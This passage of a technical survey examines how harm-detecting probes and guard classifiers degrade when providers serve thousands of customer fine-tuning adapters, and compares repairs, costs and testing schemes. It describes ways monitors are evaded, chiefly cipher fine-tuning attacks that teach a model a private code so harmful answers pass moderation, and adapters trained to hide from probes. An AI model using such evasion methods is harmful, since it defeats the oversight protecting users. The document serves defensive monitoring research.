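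3. In service, apply this map to every adapted activation and give the result to the frozen probe.

Duan fitted a separate map for each combination of model, update and layer, and tested the maps on 216 cells from the staleness benchmark. Of these, 105 didn't need repair, and realignment fixed the other 111. A cell counted as fixed if its AUROC regained at least half of what it had lost or rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71.

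However, the probes that had lost the most far exceeded the standard. The realigned privacy probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the base model, and the harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Duan also tried random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations. Both made the probes far worse, so the recovery depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

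Other results are more mixed. Shire and Kim report in *Fighting the Drift* that realignment closed much of the gap between frozen and refitted probes, but that realigned probes sometimes did worse than refitted ones, or even worse than frozen ones.

Shire and Kim then measured the false-positive rate at the old threshold after realignment, which Duan hadn't done. Duan's paper doesn't specify how to fit the map, so they tried two standard methods. *Ridge regression* allows any matrix but penalises large entries. The *Procrustes* method allows only rotations and reflections. They counted a case as off target if its false-positive rate differed from the target by more than a factor of 1.5.

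| Kind of change | Off target with ridge | Off target with Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| nine cases starting from pretrained models | 9 | 6 |
| nine chat-side updates | 9 | 4 |
| nine LoRA adapters | 9 | 3 |

None of the realigned probes was stale by Duan's AUROC criteria, so realignment preserved the ranking every time, but it often left the alarm rate wrong.

Both findings can be true because the two sets of probes needed different repairs. Duan's probes had lost their ability to rank inputs, and realignment restored it. Shire and Kim's frozen probes still ranked prompts well, so the map could only help by returning the scores to the right values, which requires more precision.

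A little algebra shows why ridge regression may fail at it. For a linear probe,

w·(Ah′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b)

so the map and the frozen probe together are just another linear probe, with the weight vector Aᵀw. With ridge regression, a provider would get exactly the same vector by never fitting the matrix at all and instead predicting the base probe's scores directly from the adapted activations, with the same penalty. Realignment of a linear probe is therefore a way to train a new probe, using the old probe's scores in place of human labels.

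Predictions from a regression usually vary less than the quantities they predict. Suppose the realigned scores keep their order but have only 85% of their former spread around the harmless average. In the running example, harmless scores then have a standard deviation of 0.85, and the threshold of 2.33 flags 0.3% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, and 60% of harmful prompts instead of 75%. AUROC stays at 0.983 because it depends only on the order of the scores.

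This shrinkage probably isn't the whole explanation. A Procrustes map can't shrink activations, and although it did better in the table, it still missed in three of the nine adapter runs. When Shire and Kim fitted the maps to a larger mix of harmful and harmless prompts, Procrustes gave the more accurate rate in only two of seven model pairs. The small sample may also matter. They fitted the maps in the table to 1,000 harmless prompts, too few to determine the matrix from the data alone, since a Mistral activation has 4,096 entries.

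The natural fix is to realign first and then reset the threshold on the realigned scores, because resetting it needs only scores from known harmless prompts. Shire and Kim say that anyone who realigns must still measure the false-positive rate. The order also affects security. When they poisoned the prompts used to fit the map, the false-positive rate changed by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cells, presumably because ten prompts carry little weight in a fit to a thousand. However, a threshold reset after realignment is as easy to poison as before.

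### Re-estimating means and variances

Many probes rescale activations before scoring them. For entry j of the activation, the probe computes

zⱼ = (hⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

where mⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that entry over the probe's training prompts. *Restandardisation* recalculates these means and standard deviations on the adapted model and keeps the weights and threshold. If an adapter has shifted or stretched individual entries, the new values cancel the change. They can't undo a rotation that mixes entries together.

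Shire and Kim got reasonable results by running the probe's original training prompts, half of them harmful, through the updated model, which brought false positives back to between 1.01 and 1.71 times the target. Updating only the means achieved about three quarters of the improvement. For a linear probe, updating the means adds the same constant to every score, so shifting the threshold would have the same effect.

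Shire and Kim tried taking the new means from live traffic, which needs no stored prompts. With traffic that was 1% harmful, false positives rose to between 4.7 and 9.8 times the target on Aegis 2.0, and to 22 and 24 times the target on WildGuardMix. This was worse than no repair in eight of the nine cases.

The problem arises because harmful prompts make up a much smaller share of traffic than of the training set. In the running example, harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, so the average is 1.5 over a half-harmful training set and 0.03 over traffic that is 1% harmful. Switching from the training average to the traffic average raises every score by 1.47, even if the adapter has changed nothing. The threshold is then 0.86 standard deviations above the harmless average instead of 2.33, and it flags about 19% of harmless prompts.

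The same calculation explains why the better probes were affected more. The jump is about half the distance between the two classes, so it is larger for probes that separate them better. If scores are normally distributed, a probe with an AUROC of 0.917, typical of the Aegis cases, would overshoot to about 9%, and one with 0.970, typical of WildGuardMix, to about 15%. The real figures for WildGuardMix were higher than that, but the calculation correctly ranks WildGuardMix above Aegis.

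Restandardisation fails in the same way if the reference set is purely harmless. It requires the training prompts, or others with the same balance of classes. A provider that reused the harmless prompts it needs for resetting the threshold would make matters worse.

### Probes that read angles to fixed examples

The repairs so far all require some work on every adapter. Bakker and Louizos instead designed a probe that depends less on the exact coordinates of the activations. It describes a prompt by how its activation compares with those of a fixed set of example prompts, called *anchors*:

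1. Choose the anchors from the training data (300 in most of their tasks), run them through the original model and store their activations.
2. For each new prompt, collect the activations from several layers and join them end to end into one long vector u. Do the same for each anchor to get its vector v.
3. Compute the angle between u and every v.
4. Give the resulting list of angles to an ordinary linear probe.

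The formula for the angle, in radians, is

s(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. For instance, u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) both have length 5 and a dot product of 24, so the angle is arccos(24/25), or 0.28 radians (about 16°). Doubling u's length changes nothing. With 300 anchors, the probe reads 300 angles regardless of the model's width or depth.

Bakker and Louizos trained such probes on XSTest, froze them, and then fine-tuned the two Qwen2.5 models on refusals. This is the same experiment in which standard probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC. The table compares the losses, each averaged over nine runs. The combined version joins six layers into one vector, while each single-layer figure is the average of six separate probes.

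| Model and adapter | Examples | Standard, single layers | Anchored, six layers combined | Anchored, single layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, QLoRA | 256 | −9.3 | −4.2 | −7.4 |
| 3B, QLoRA | 512 | −9.8 | −3.3 | −7.1 |
| 3B, LoRA | 256 | −9.7 | −3.3 | −6.8 |
| 3B, LoRA | 512 | −8.0 | −3.6 | −4.0 |
| 7B, QLoRA | 256 | −4.8 | −0.1 | −6.7 |
| 7B, QLoRA | 512 | −5.8 | −1.2 | −7.5 |
| 7B, LoRA | 256 | −8.1 | −0.3 | −13.0 |
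| 7B, LoRA | 512 | −5.1 | −0.4 | −6.5 |

The combined anchored probe cut the losses by more than half on the smaller model and nearly eliminated them on the larger one. This is the best result for any probe that needs no further work after an adapter is added.

It is less clear that the anchors cause the benefit. On single layers, anchoring helped on the 3B model but hurt in all four settings on the 7B model. Much of the benefit may come from combining six layers, because damage at one of them then matters less. A fair comparison would include a standard probe that also reads all six layers together, but the table doesn't have one.

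Running the anchors through the adapted model again to refresh their activations did not improve the combined probe. Refreshed anchors worked about as well as the originals in some settings and worse in others. With 512 examples on the 3B model, refreshing them increased the loss under LoRA from 3.6 to 6.5 points. If an adapter rotated every activation in the same way, refreshing the anchors would restore every angle exactly and should have helped. The probe's robustness therefore doesn't come mainly from cancelling a common rotation. A provider can encode the anchors once and use them for every tenant.

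The anchored probe loses little accuracy on an unmodified model. To test safety monitoring, Bakker and Louizos had models answer prompts from two public collections, used Llama Guard to label the answers, and trained probes to predict the labels. Anchoring lowered AUROC from 0.965 to 0.949 on BeaverTails and from 0.886 to 0.875 on Toxic-chat. It raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.818 on a different task, predicting from the first 128 tokens whether a model would solve a maths problem.

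They also moved frozen probes between entirely different models, which is a harsher test than adding an adapter. The safety probes kept an average of 85% of their advantage over chance, with an AUROC of 0.864 on BeaverTails and 0.836 on Toxic-chat. Some transfers failed outright:

- Probes for correct answers on TruthfulQA, a trivia test, fell to near chance on Llama-3.2-3B regardless of which model they came from.
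- The maths probe scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, where a newly trained probe scored 0.787.
- On BeaverTails, the safety probe scored 0.630 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 on GPT-OSS-20B, though these models gave so few unsafe answers that both figures are rough.

In the first two failures, the activations still contained the information, but the transferred probe couldn't detect it. Adding an adapter changes a model far less than replacing the model does, so such failures should be rarer among tenants. A provider would still need labelled prompts to notice one.

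The adapter experiments are also limited. Every adapter learned refusals from at most 512 examples, and Bakker and Louizos measured AUROC, not the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold. Anchored probes may well need their thresholds reset as often as ordinary ones do.

### One probe trained on many adapters

A provider with thousands of adapters could also use some of them as training data. It would run its labelled prompts through the base model and, say, fifty adapters, pool all the activations and fit a single probe. The prompts keep their labels, so this requires no new ones. (A probe that reads answers is different, because each adapter writes its own answers and somebody has to label them.)

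Pooling data from different adapters helps if adapters tend to disturb the same directions. Suppose harmless activations centre on (0, 0) and harmful ones on (2, 2), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A probe trained on the base model gives both coordinates equal weight. Suppose adapters then shift the first coordinate by varying amounts, with a standard deviation of 2, and leave the second alone. The best linear probe for the pooled data gives the second coordinate five times the weight of the first.

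| | Base-trained probe | Pooled probe |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 1) | (1, 5) |
| AUROC on the base model | 0.977 | 0.952 |
| False positives under a +2 shift, 1% target | 18% | 2.7% |

The pooled probe is somewhat less accurate but much less sensitive to the shift. It has learned this only for the first number, and an adapter that moved the second would do more damage than before.

There is some evidence that probes trained on several models carry over to new ones. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses "adapter" in a different sense, for a component that connects a model's activations to a shared space. It trained probes once in that space, on activations pooled from several models, and applied them unchanged to each model, including OLMo, a later addition. On two-way classifications, these probes performed about as well as probes fitted separately to each model's own activations.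 The experiment used balanced classes and no threshold tuning, so it is poor evidence about false alarms at a 1% target. Each new model also needs its own connection to the shared space, so the method is partly a form of realignment.

Wilhelm and colleagues' reward-hacking monitor supports the same conclusion. It learned from two adapters per model and worked on blends of their training data. The CIFR probe, which was trained on pooled fine-tunes, also supports it. For harmfulness probes under customers' adapters, the main uncertainty is how well fifty adapters represent the next five thousand. A provider can estimate this by holding some adapters out of training and testing the probe on them.

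### Storage for 5,000 adapters

The methods need very different amounts of storage. The figures assume activations with 4,096 entries, stored at two bytes per number, and are for one probe at one layer, except where the table gives six.

| What the provider stores for each adapter | Numbers per adapter | Size per adapter | Total for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a threshold | 1 | 2 bytes | 10 KB |
| a probe (weights and constant) | 4,097 | 8.2 KB | 41 MB |
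| means and standard deviations | 8,192 | 16.4 KB | 82 MB |
| a rank-64 realignment map | 528,384 | 1.06 MB | 5.3 GB |
| refreshed activations of 300 anchors, six layers | 7,372,800 | 14.7 MB | 74 GB |
| a full realignment map | 16,781,312 | 33.6 MB | 168 GB |

For the whole service, a pooled probe takes 8.2 KB and anchors with fixed activations take 14.7 MB at six layers. The anchors would take 79 MB if the probe read all 32 layers of a model of this width. Either method would probably also need a threshold for each adapter.

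The median adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 42 million parameters, so 5,000 adapters take up about 420 GB at two bytes per parameter. Full realignment maps would add 40% to that, while separate probes would add about 0.01%.

A provider rarely needs to keep the full maps. A map and a linear probe combine into one weight vector, so the provider can store that vector and discard the matrix, which reduces storage from 168 GB to 41 MB. Restandardisation can be combined with the weights in the same way. Storing the matrix takes less space than storing separate weight vectors only if the provider runs more than about 4,096 linear probes at that layer. Keeping the matrices also lets the provider convert a future base-model probe for every existing adapter without rerunning any prompts.

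A low-rank map would keep that advantage and be much smaller. It stores a correction to the activation, much as LoRA stores a correction to a weight matrix. The table's rank of 64 is the highest that Dingeto needed for nearly full recovery, but Dingeto's models were tiny, and activations with 4,096 entries might need a higher rank.

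## Do monitors that read text avoid the problem?

A text classifier needs none of these repairs, because an adapter can't change the score it gives to a particular text.

The text that a monitor reads can still differ from the text it was trained on. Companies pay for fine-tuning because a general model doesn't suit their work, so their users probably write about more specialised subjects than the people whose prompts trained the classifier. The adapter also affects the model's answers, and it can enable the model to understand text that the classifier can't.

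### Specialised subjects

*ExpGuard* includes a test of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law, written so that the harm is hard to see without expert knowledge. For example, a request to hide "haircuts" sounds silly unless the reader knows that a haircut in finance is a deduction from an asset's value to allow for risk. The table compares F1 on this test with average F1 on public benchmarks of general text. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are *guard models*, or guards, which are language models fine-tuned as text classifiers.

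| Monitor | Prompts, general | Prompts, specialised | Answers, general | Answers, specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.367 | 0.005 | 0.334 | 0.006 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.481 | 0.141 | 0.307 | 0.026 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.789 | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.842 |
| WildGuard | 0.842 | 0.844 | 0.788 | 0.774 |
| ExpGuard | 0.857 | 0.933 | 0.785 | 0.927 |

The two commercial services caught almost nothing. On average, WildGuard did about as well on specialised text as on general text, but its F1 score on medical answers was only 0.628. Comparisons between test sets are rough because F1 depends on the share of harmful items in each set.

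ExpGuard's lead should be discounted somewhat, because the same pipeline produced its training data and the test. Without the specialised examples in its training, its score on prompts fell from 0.933 to 0.853, close to WildGuard's. Its score on answers fell only from 0.927 to 0.920, so something else explains most of its lead there. The labels also reflect a particular view of harm. One example labelled harmful is a question about how to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds, which a tenant in the betting business might consider ordinary.

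A guard's performance also varies a lot by subject. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on examples built from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields. About half the examples are safe, so a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.816 on cybersecurity, 0.496 on finance and 0.138 on code generation. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B varied less, from 0.638 on code generation to 0.904 on finance.

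The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion one, and Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that small guards can beat large ones. That finding is in doubt because the small version scored between 0.46 and 0.52 in every field, and a coin toss would score 0.50. Its F1 and recall (its true-positive rate) fit random guessing almost exactly. Its scores vary little across fields because it can't tell safe from unsafe in any of them.

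The guards mostly erred by missing unsafe content. On social media content, 70% of their flags were correct on average, but they caught only 48% of the unsafe items. A tenant with an unusual subject may therefore produce few alarms, which an operator could easily mistake for good behaviour.

Switching to a probe doesn't solve this, because unfamiliar traffic seems to hurt both kinds of monitor. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) trained probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts. Their best probe had an F1 of 0.729, compared with 0.708 for WildGuard, a text-reading monitor also trained on WildGuardMix. A probe trained on ToxicChat itself reached 0.845.

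### Format and language

The format of a request can also affect how well a guard works. In the code and cybersecurity tests, Kang and colleagues compared conversations with single statements and instructions. Of the 14 guards that worked well enough to compare, 12 did better on conversations about code and 13 did better on conversations about cybersecurity, by more than five points on average. The researchers attribute this to the extra context in conversations. A tenant whose software sends bare instructions might get weaker monitoring than one that runs a chatbot, even in the same field.

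Input length can also limit text monitors. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) trained a small guard that classifies text in one pass, and it matched a much larger guard that writes out its reasoning first. The small guard should be cheaper to run, but it processes at most 512 tokens at a time. A law firm's provider would have to split a contract into many pieces, and the guard could miss harmful requests that are only recognizable as a whole.

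A tenant may also work in a language that the guard handles poorly. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of models it tested scored highest in English. One 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.986 in English, and the paper warns that such scores overstate how well a guard will do in languages with less training data. Even within one language, a guard can miss requests that use local slang. *LionGuard 2* (2025) shows a request full of Singaporean slang and acronyms getting past both a chatbot's own refusals and OpenAI's moderation service. The paper's own guard was built for local usage, and the Singapore government uses it.

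Language is probably the easiest of these gaps to close. *CREST* (2025) trained a guard on some languages and tested it on others. The guard beat other guards in French, Italian and Portuguese, none of which were in its training data, and it scored nearly as well on unseen languages with little available text as on those it was trained on. A provider can also look up which languages its tenants use, which is much easier than working out which specialist knowledge its guard lacks.

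### Codes that only the adapted model understands

More training data won't help a classifier decode a disguised answer if it doesn't have the key. People attacking Anthropic's older classifiers sometimes had the model disguise its answers so that they made sense only alongside the prompt. The exchange classifier addresses this by reading the prompt and answer together. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the rate of serious vulnerabilities found fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, although the lower figure is based on only two vulnerabilities. The method works because the key to the disguise is somewhere in the conversation, but fine-tuning can put the key in the adapter's weights, which text classifiers don't read.

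*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this threat, Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness (CIFR). The attacker is a customer whose training examples look harmless one by one but together teach the model a private code. The customer can then send harmful requests and get answers in that code.

Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B separately on each of a series of datasets. Some were harmless, such as general instructions and questions about proteins, and seven taught the model a code and harmful answers in it. The researchers then compared four monitors:

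- OpenAI's moderation service, an ordinary text classifier.
- A Claude model with instructions to look for harmful content and coded messages.
- A self-check, in which the fine-tuned model judges the request under similar instructions.
- A linear probe on the fine-tuned model's activations at layer 32, for the last token of the request.

The table shows the share of coded harmful requests that each monitor caught. The last column gives each monitor's accuracy on the harmlessly fine-tuned models, which were tested with a mix of ordinary questions and harmful requests in plain text.

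| Monitor | Five codes that look scrambled | Two codes that look like ordinary text | Harmless fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| moderation service | 0% | 0% and 0.2% | 66–99.8% |
| prompted Claude model | 100% | 46% and 81% | 83–99.7% |
| self-check | 99.7–99.9% | 87% and 89% | 86–99.9% |
| probe | 96.8–100% | 99.3% and 100% | 99.6–100% |

The moderation service is the closest of the four to a standard text classifier, and it failed almost completely. The Claude model caught every request in a code that looked scrambled, but it probably didn't need to understand them, because its instructions were to reject encrypted messages. Its accuracy on the protein tests was above 99%, so it wasn't just flagging every odd string of letters. The model did much worse when the coded text looked innocent.

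*ExpGuard* found a similar pattern in ordinary guards, some of which flagged harmful specialised prompts more often after a jailbreak had disguised them. The researchers suspect that these guards detected the disguise but not the harm.

The self-check has an advantage because the fine-tuned model can decode the messages. But the attacker chose that model's training data and could have included examples that train it to approve harmful requests. The benchmark's attackers didn't try this, so its figures probably overstate how well the self-check works.

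The probe did best overall. Youstra and colleagues trained it on activations pooled from several fine-tuned models, rather than on the base model's, and some of those models had learned four of the seven codes. It still caught 96.8% to 99.5% of requests in the three codes it had not seen, one of which was of a new type. The probe had limited success with unfamiliar codes when they trained it on plain text alone. Adding one type of code to the training data improved it greatly, and adding more types brought smaller improvements. To get these results, a provider would therefore have to build some malicious fine-tunes of its own and train the probe on their activations.

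The probe's result is hard to interpret because every coded request in the benchmark is harmful. The researchers left harmless use of a malicious fine-tune undefined. A probe that had only learned to recognise coded text would score just as well as one that recognised harm, but it might raise an alarm on every request from a tenant with a legitimate private notation.

Youstra and colleagues also searched the activations for more directions that reveal harm. They fitted a probe, removed the direction it used, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated this 500 times. The first hundred directions all separated harmful from harmless inputs almost perfectly on test data, and performance stayed above chance until about the 300th. If an adapter spoils one direction, a provider has many others to try. But the researchers also conclude that any single probe may miss harm that shows up along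 other directions.

### Can a base-trained probe read the code?

A later experiment had more favorable results for probes trained on the base model. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect requests about chemical and biological weapons. They then trained adapters that taught the model five codes, and attached the probe without retraining it.

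When the base model read the coded requests without an adapter, the probe's AUROC was about 0.60, not far above chance. With the adapter, it rose to as much as 0.9885, close to the 0.999 that the probe achieved on plain text. Once the model can decode a request, it apparently represents the meaning much as it would if the request were in plain English, and the old probe can detect it.

This seems to contradict the finding that training on plain text is not enough, but the experiments differ. The probe from He and colleagues reads every layer of the model, while the CIFR probe reads one. Some of its training data also contained disguised requests. He and colleagues report AUROC, whereas Youstra and colleagues report accuracy at a threshold. The two results are compatible if the codes moved the scores without changing their order. Nobody has shown that a probe trained on the base model keeps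 its false-positive rate on such a model.

Customers can also train adapters to hide from probes, so reading the adapted model's activations offers no guarantee either.

### A second pass through the base model

A provider can keep an adapter from affecting a probe by running the text through the model twice. The adapted model answers the request, and the server also runs the same text through the base model with no adapter attached. The probe reads the activations from this second pass. The displacement d is then exactly zero, so the frozen probe gives the same score it would give without the adapter, and its threshold needs no adjustment for the adapter.

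This adds less overhead than it might seem. The base model only has to read the text, so it can process all the tokens in parallel instead of generating them one at a time. It can also stop at the layer the probe reads, which saves about 60% of the pass for McKenzie and colleagues' probe at layer 31 of 80. The base model's weights are already on the GPU, so the provider doesn't have to load a second model. The provider can check answers the same way, feeding the base model a batch of new tokens at a time while the adapted model continues to write.

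Meyoyan and Del Corro measured the delay that guard models add. Their 3-billion-parameter model took 26 milliseconds to read a prompt and produce one token. Running WildGuard before it raised the total to 100 milliseconds, and running Llama Guard 3 instead raised it to 123. A second full pass through the served model would bring the total to about 53 milliseconds, even if the two passes ran one after the other. The guards also increased peak GPU memory from 6.5 GB to 21 and 23 GB. The tests handled one request at a time. They also stopped after one token, so the delay would be a much smaller share of the time needed for a full answer.

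The weakness of the second pass is that the base model lacks what the adapter has learned. The AUROC of 0.60 that He and colleagues measured without the adapter in effect shows how well the second pass handles coded text, and it is only slightly better than chance (0.50). The second pass could also fail without an attacker. If a chemical company's training data use internal product numbers, its adapted model may have learned which number stands for a dangerous compound when the base model has not.

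The second pass also does nothing about unusual traffic, so a tenant that sells security tools would still get more false alarms than average.

Running the probe on both passes also lets the provider measure w·d on the tenant's real traffic. A few requests that score far higher with the adapter than without it are worth reviewing, because the adapted model may have interpreted something that the base model couldn't.

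### A guard served as one more adapter

The second pass can use a guard adapter instead of a linear probe. The provider trains this adapter on the base model with labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. After the tenant's adapter generates an answer, the guard adapter classifies the conversation as safe or unsafe. The tenant's adapter isn't active during this second pass, so it can't shift the guard's scores.

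Guards of this kind already exist. *AEGIS* (2024) trained one as a rank-16 adapter with 11,000 examples, and *IndicGuard* (2026) used the same rank to build a guard for Indian languages on Google's Gemma-3. But an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so a provider would usually have to train its own guard.

Using an adapter as the guard saves memory compared with running a separate guard model. A separate guard with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. He et al. trained a rank-32 classifier adapter for Llama-3.1-8B with about 90 million parameters, which take 180 MB. The adapter wasn't clearly better than their probe, which has only 262,000 parameters, on log-space AUROC, a metric that gives more weight to low false-positive rates.

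| Test | Probe | Classifier adapter |
|---|---|---|
| biological weapons | 0.822 | 0.824 |
| chemical weapons | 0.763 | 0.664 |
| general high-stakes conversations | 0.665 | 0.740 |

The adapter's advantage on general conversations may matter most to a provider with many kinds of tenant. It is less clear what a guard loses by being an adapter instead of a fully fine-tuned model. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) points out that published comparisons of guards vary several things at once. For instance, two LoRA guards were compared with fully fine-tuned guards that had different base models and training data.

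In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) put a whole moderation system into adapters. One adapter, the router, classifies a finished answer as harmless or as one of several kinds of harm. If it finds harm, it calls another adapter trained to rewrite answers of that kind. The router's F1 was above 0.80 across six categories. But the labels came from Granite Guardian, so the score measures agreement with another guard, including on any answers that guard mislabeled.

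An ordinary guard adapter has to read the whole conversation from the beginning, because it can't use the KV cache from the tenant's request. Activated LoRA, the variant Campbell and colleagues use, can reuse the base model's cache, but a tenant's adapter produces a different one.

### Classifiers that share the model's layers

Anthropic has tested a design between a probe and a full guard. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng et al., 2025) describes copying the last layer of a large Claude model and retraining the copy to classify prompts. The rest of the model runs once, and its activations go to both the original last layer, which continues the conversation, and the retrained copy. To get a verdict from the copy, the server ends the prompt with a question about whether the prompt contains harmful biological information.

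The classifiers were trained on about 70,000 artificial prompts and tested on disguised requests about biological weapons, some of them written by people trying to break an earlier system. Retraining a single layer worked about as well as using a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size, and retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement. A linear probe on each token, with a moving average of the scores, matched a separate classifier about 2% of the main model's size. The results may be too favourable because none of the requests came from people trying to beat the new classifiers.

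A shared server would lose much of the benefit. The retrained layer reads activations from the layers below it, so an adapter can shift its inputs just as it shifts a probe's. The experiment involved no customer adapters, so it doesn't show whether the retrained layer is affected more or less than a linear probe.

The provider could keep the classifier's inputs stable by rerunning the shared layers without the adapter, but that would require a second pass. It could instead forbid adapters in the lower layers and have the classifier branch off where the adapters begin. If adapters were forbidden in the lower 18 of 32 layers, the classifier would need its own version of the upper 14, which would take about 44% of the compute of a full pass, unless a smaller network on top of layer 18 proved good enough.

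### What each option costs

Cunningham and colleagues use a standard approximation in which a pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token. A linear probe that reads L layers of width d takes about 2Ld operations per token. For Gemma 3 27B, they estimate that probing every layer takes 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes 8 billion.

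The table shows the extra compute needed to monitor a text, as a share of the compute the served model uses in one pass over that text. The figures for the self-check and the retrained layer come from illustrative compute values that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues published in place of confidential ones. The second pass stops at layer 18 of 32 in the smaller model and layer 31 of 80 in the larger.

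| Monitor | 8B base model | 70B base model | Extra weights in memory | Runs on the adapted model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear probe | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | almost none | yes |
| self-check | about 3% | about 3% | none | yes |
| one retrained layer | about 4% | about 4% | one layer | yes |
| second pass with a probe | 56% | 39% | almost none | no |
| guard adapter | just over 100% | just over 100% | 180 MB (8B) | no |
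| separate 8B guard | 100% | 11% | 16 GB | no |

All of these designs involve the trade-off described in the last column. A monitor that runs on the adapted model can use whatever the adapter has learned, but running there also lets the adapter shift the monitor's scores. Monitors that avoid this problem can't decode the adapter's private codes.

The table also shows that a guard adapter saves memory but not compute. With a 70-billion-parameter base model, it needs about nine times as much computation as a separate 8-billion-parameter guard. It is therefore most useful when the base model is small or GPU memory is scarce.

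A cascade would reduce this overhead. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Anthropic's newest system sent 5.5% of exchanges to its larger classifier and used 3.5% of the compute of the older pair of classifiers. At that 5.5% rate, a guard adapter would add about 5.6% of a pass per request on average.

But an adapter can shift the scores of the probe that selects those requests. If it raised the scores on harmless traffic by one standard deviation, and they were normally distributed, the share sent on would rise from 5.5% to about 27%, and the average compute per request would rise too. Lowering the scores by the same amount would cut the share to about 0.5%.

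Combining a probe with a text classifier still makes sense, because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, two external classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than their probe's scores did with an external classifier's. Averaging the probe's scores with a small classifier's worked better than using either alone or averaging two classifiers.

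Averaging the two scores works poorly for coded requests, however. Anthropic's system weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Suppose scores above zero mean harmful, and the probe detects the harm in a coded request and scores it +3, while the classifier scores it −5 because the text looks innocent. The combined score is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 5 = −0.6, so the request passes. Flagging a request when either monitor's score is high enough would catch it, but the tenant would then get false alarms from both.

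## How much checking do thousands of adapters need?

A monitor that runs on the adapted model can work for one customer's adapter and fail for another's, so the provider has to test it on each adapter. Suppose a provider serves 5,000 adapters on one base model and has set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The simplest test is to run 1,000 harmless prompts through each adapted model and count the flags. If the false-positive rate is still 1%, the probe should flag about ten. That count has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 3.1, so 95% of the time the measured rate would fall between roughly 0.4% and 1.6%.

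Suppose the provider tests 5,000 adapters and investigates every one whose count has at least doubled, to 20 or more, or at least halved, to five or fewer. About 7% of adapters with an unchanged rate would qualify by chance, or 350 if all 5,000 are unchanged, and nearly all of these would be adapters whose counts had halved. The test would catch only about half of the adapters whose true rate had risen to 2%, but 98% of those whose rate had risen to 3%.

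The provider can remove much of this noise by reusing the prompts that set the threshold. The base model flags exactly ten of those, so an adapter that doesn't change the scores will also flag ten, and any difference comes from the adapter. This measures how much the adapter changes the rate, but not whether the threshold was right.

Testing all 5,000 adapters on 1,000 prompts each takes five million forward passes, repeated whenever the base model or the probe changes. At two operations per parameter per token, a 200-token prompt takes 3.2 trillion operations on an 8-billion-parameter model. One GPU sustaining 150 trillion operations per second would finish the whole fleet in about 30 hours, or 11 days for a 70-billion-parameter model. Testing a single new adapter on the smaller model would take about 21 seconds.

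If the provider has saved the activations, it can test a new probe at the same layer without running new passes. At one 4,096-number vector per prompt, the whole fleet's activations take up 41 GB. A new base model requires new passes, but the provider then also has to retrain the adapters. Training on 1,000 examples twice takes at least as much computation as 4,000 forward passes, because each example goes forwards and then backwards through the model each time. Testing would therefore add at most a quarter to the computation needed for retraining, if the prompts and training examples are of similar length.

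### What the errors add up to

Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check estimates the false-positive rate from the mean and spread of the harmless scores. In their LoRA runs, it flagged 95.9% of the failures and passed 98.8% of the rest. The table applies those rates to 5,000 adapters. Nobody knows what share of a real fleet would fail, so the table shows three possibilities.

| Adapters that fail | Failures caught | Failures missed | Sound adapters flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
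|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (1%) | 48 | 2 | 59 | 45% |
| 500 (10%) | 480 | 20 | 54 | 90% |
| 2,500 (50%) | 2,398 | 102 | 30 | 99% |

These numbers look manageable, but they come from nine training runs of one Mistral model. Each test covered one layer of one run, and layers of the same run tend to fail together, so the rates are much less certain than their three digits imply.

The table could be far off if Shire and Kim's less favourable results apply to the provider's adapters. The check caught only about one failure in nine among the Alpaca adapters, which failed mildly. If 500 of the provider's adapters failed as mildly, it would catch about 56 and miss 444. The pass rate on the safety adapters was 78.4% without the leaked test prompts, and at that rate the check would flag 972 of 4,500 sound adapters instead of 54.

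The provider could re-set the threshold for all 5,000 adapters instead of deciding which of these flags to believe. The pass that produces the scores for the check also produces everything needed to do this. Re-setting the threshold would fix the false alarms, but it wouldn't show whether each probe still catches harmful prompts.

To find that out, the provider needs labelled harmful prompts, but it can use the same ones for every adapter. Using a hundred would add 500,000 passes. If the probe normally catches 75% of harmful prompts, a hundred prompts give a 95% range of about 67% to 83%. That is precise enough to detect a drop to 37%, but not a drop of five percentage points.

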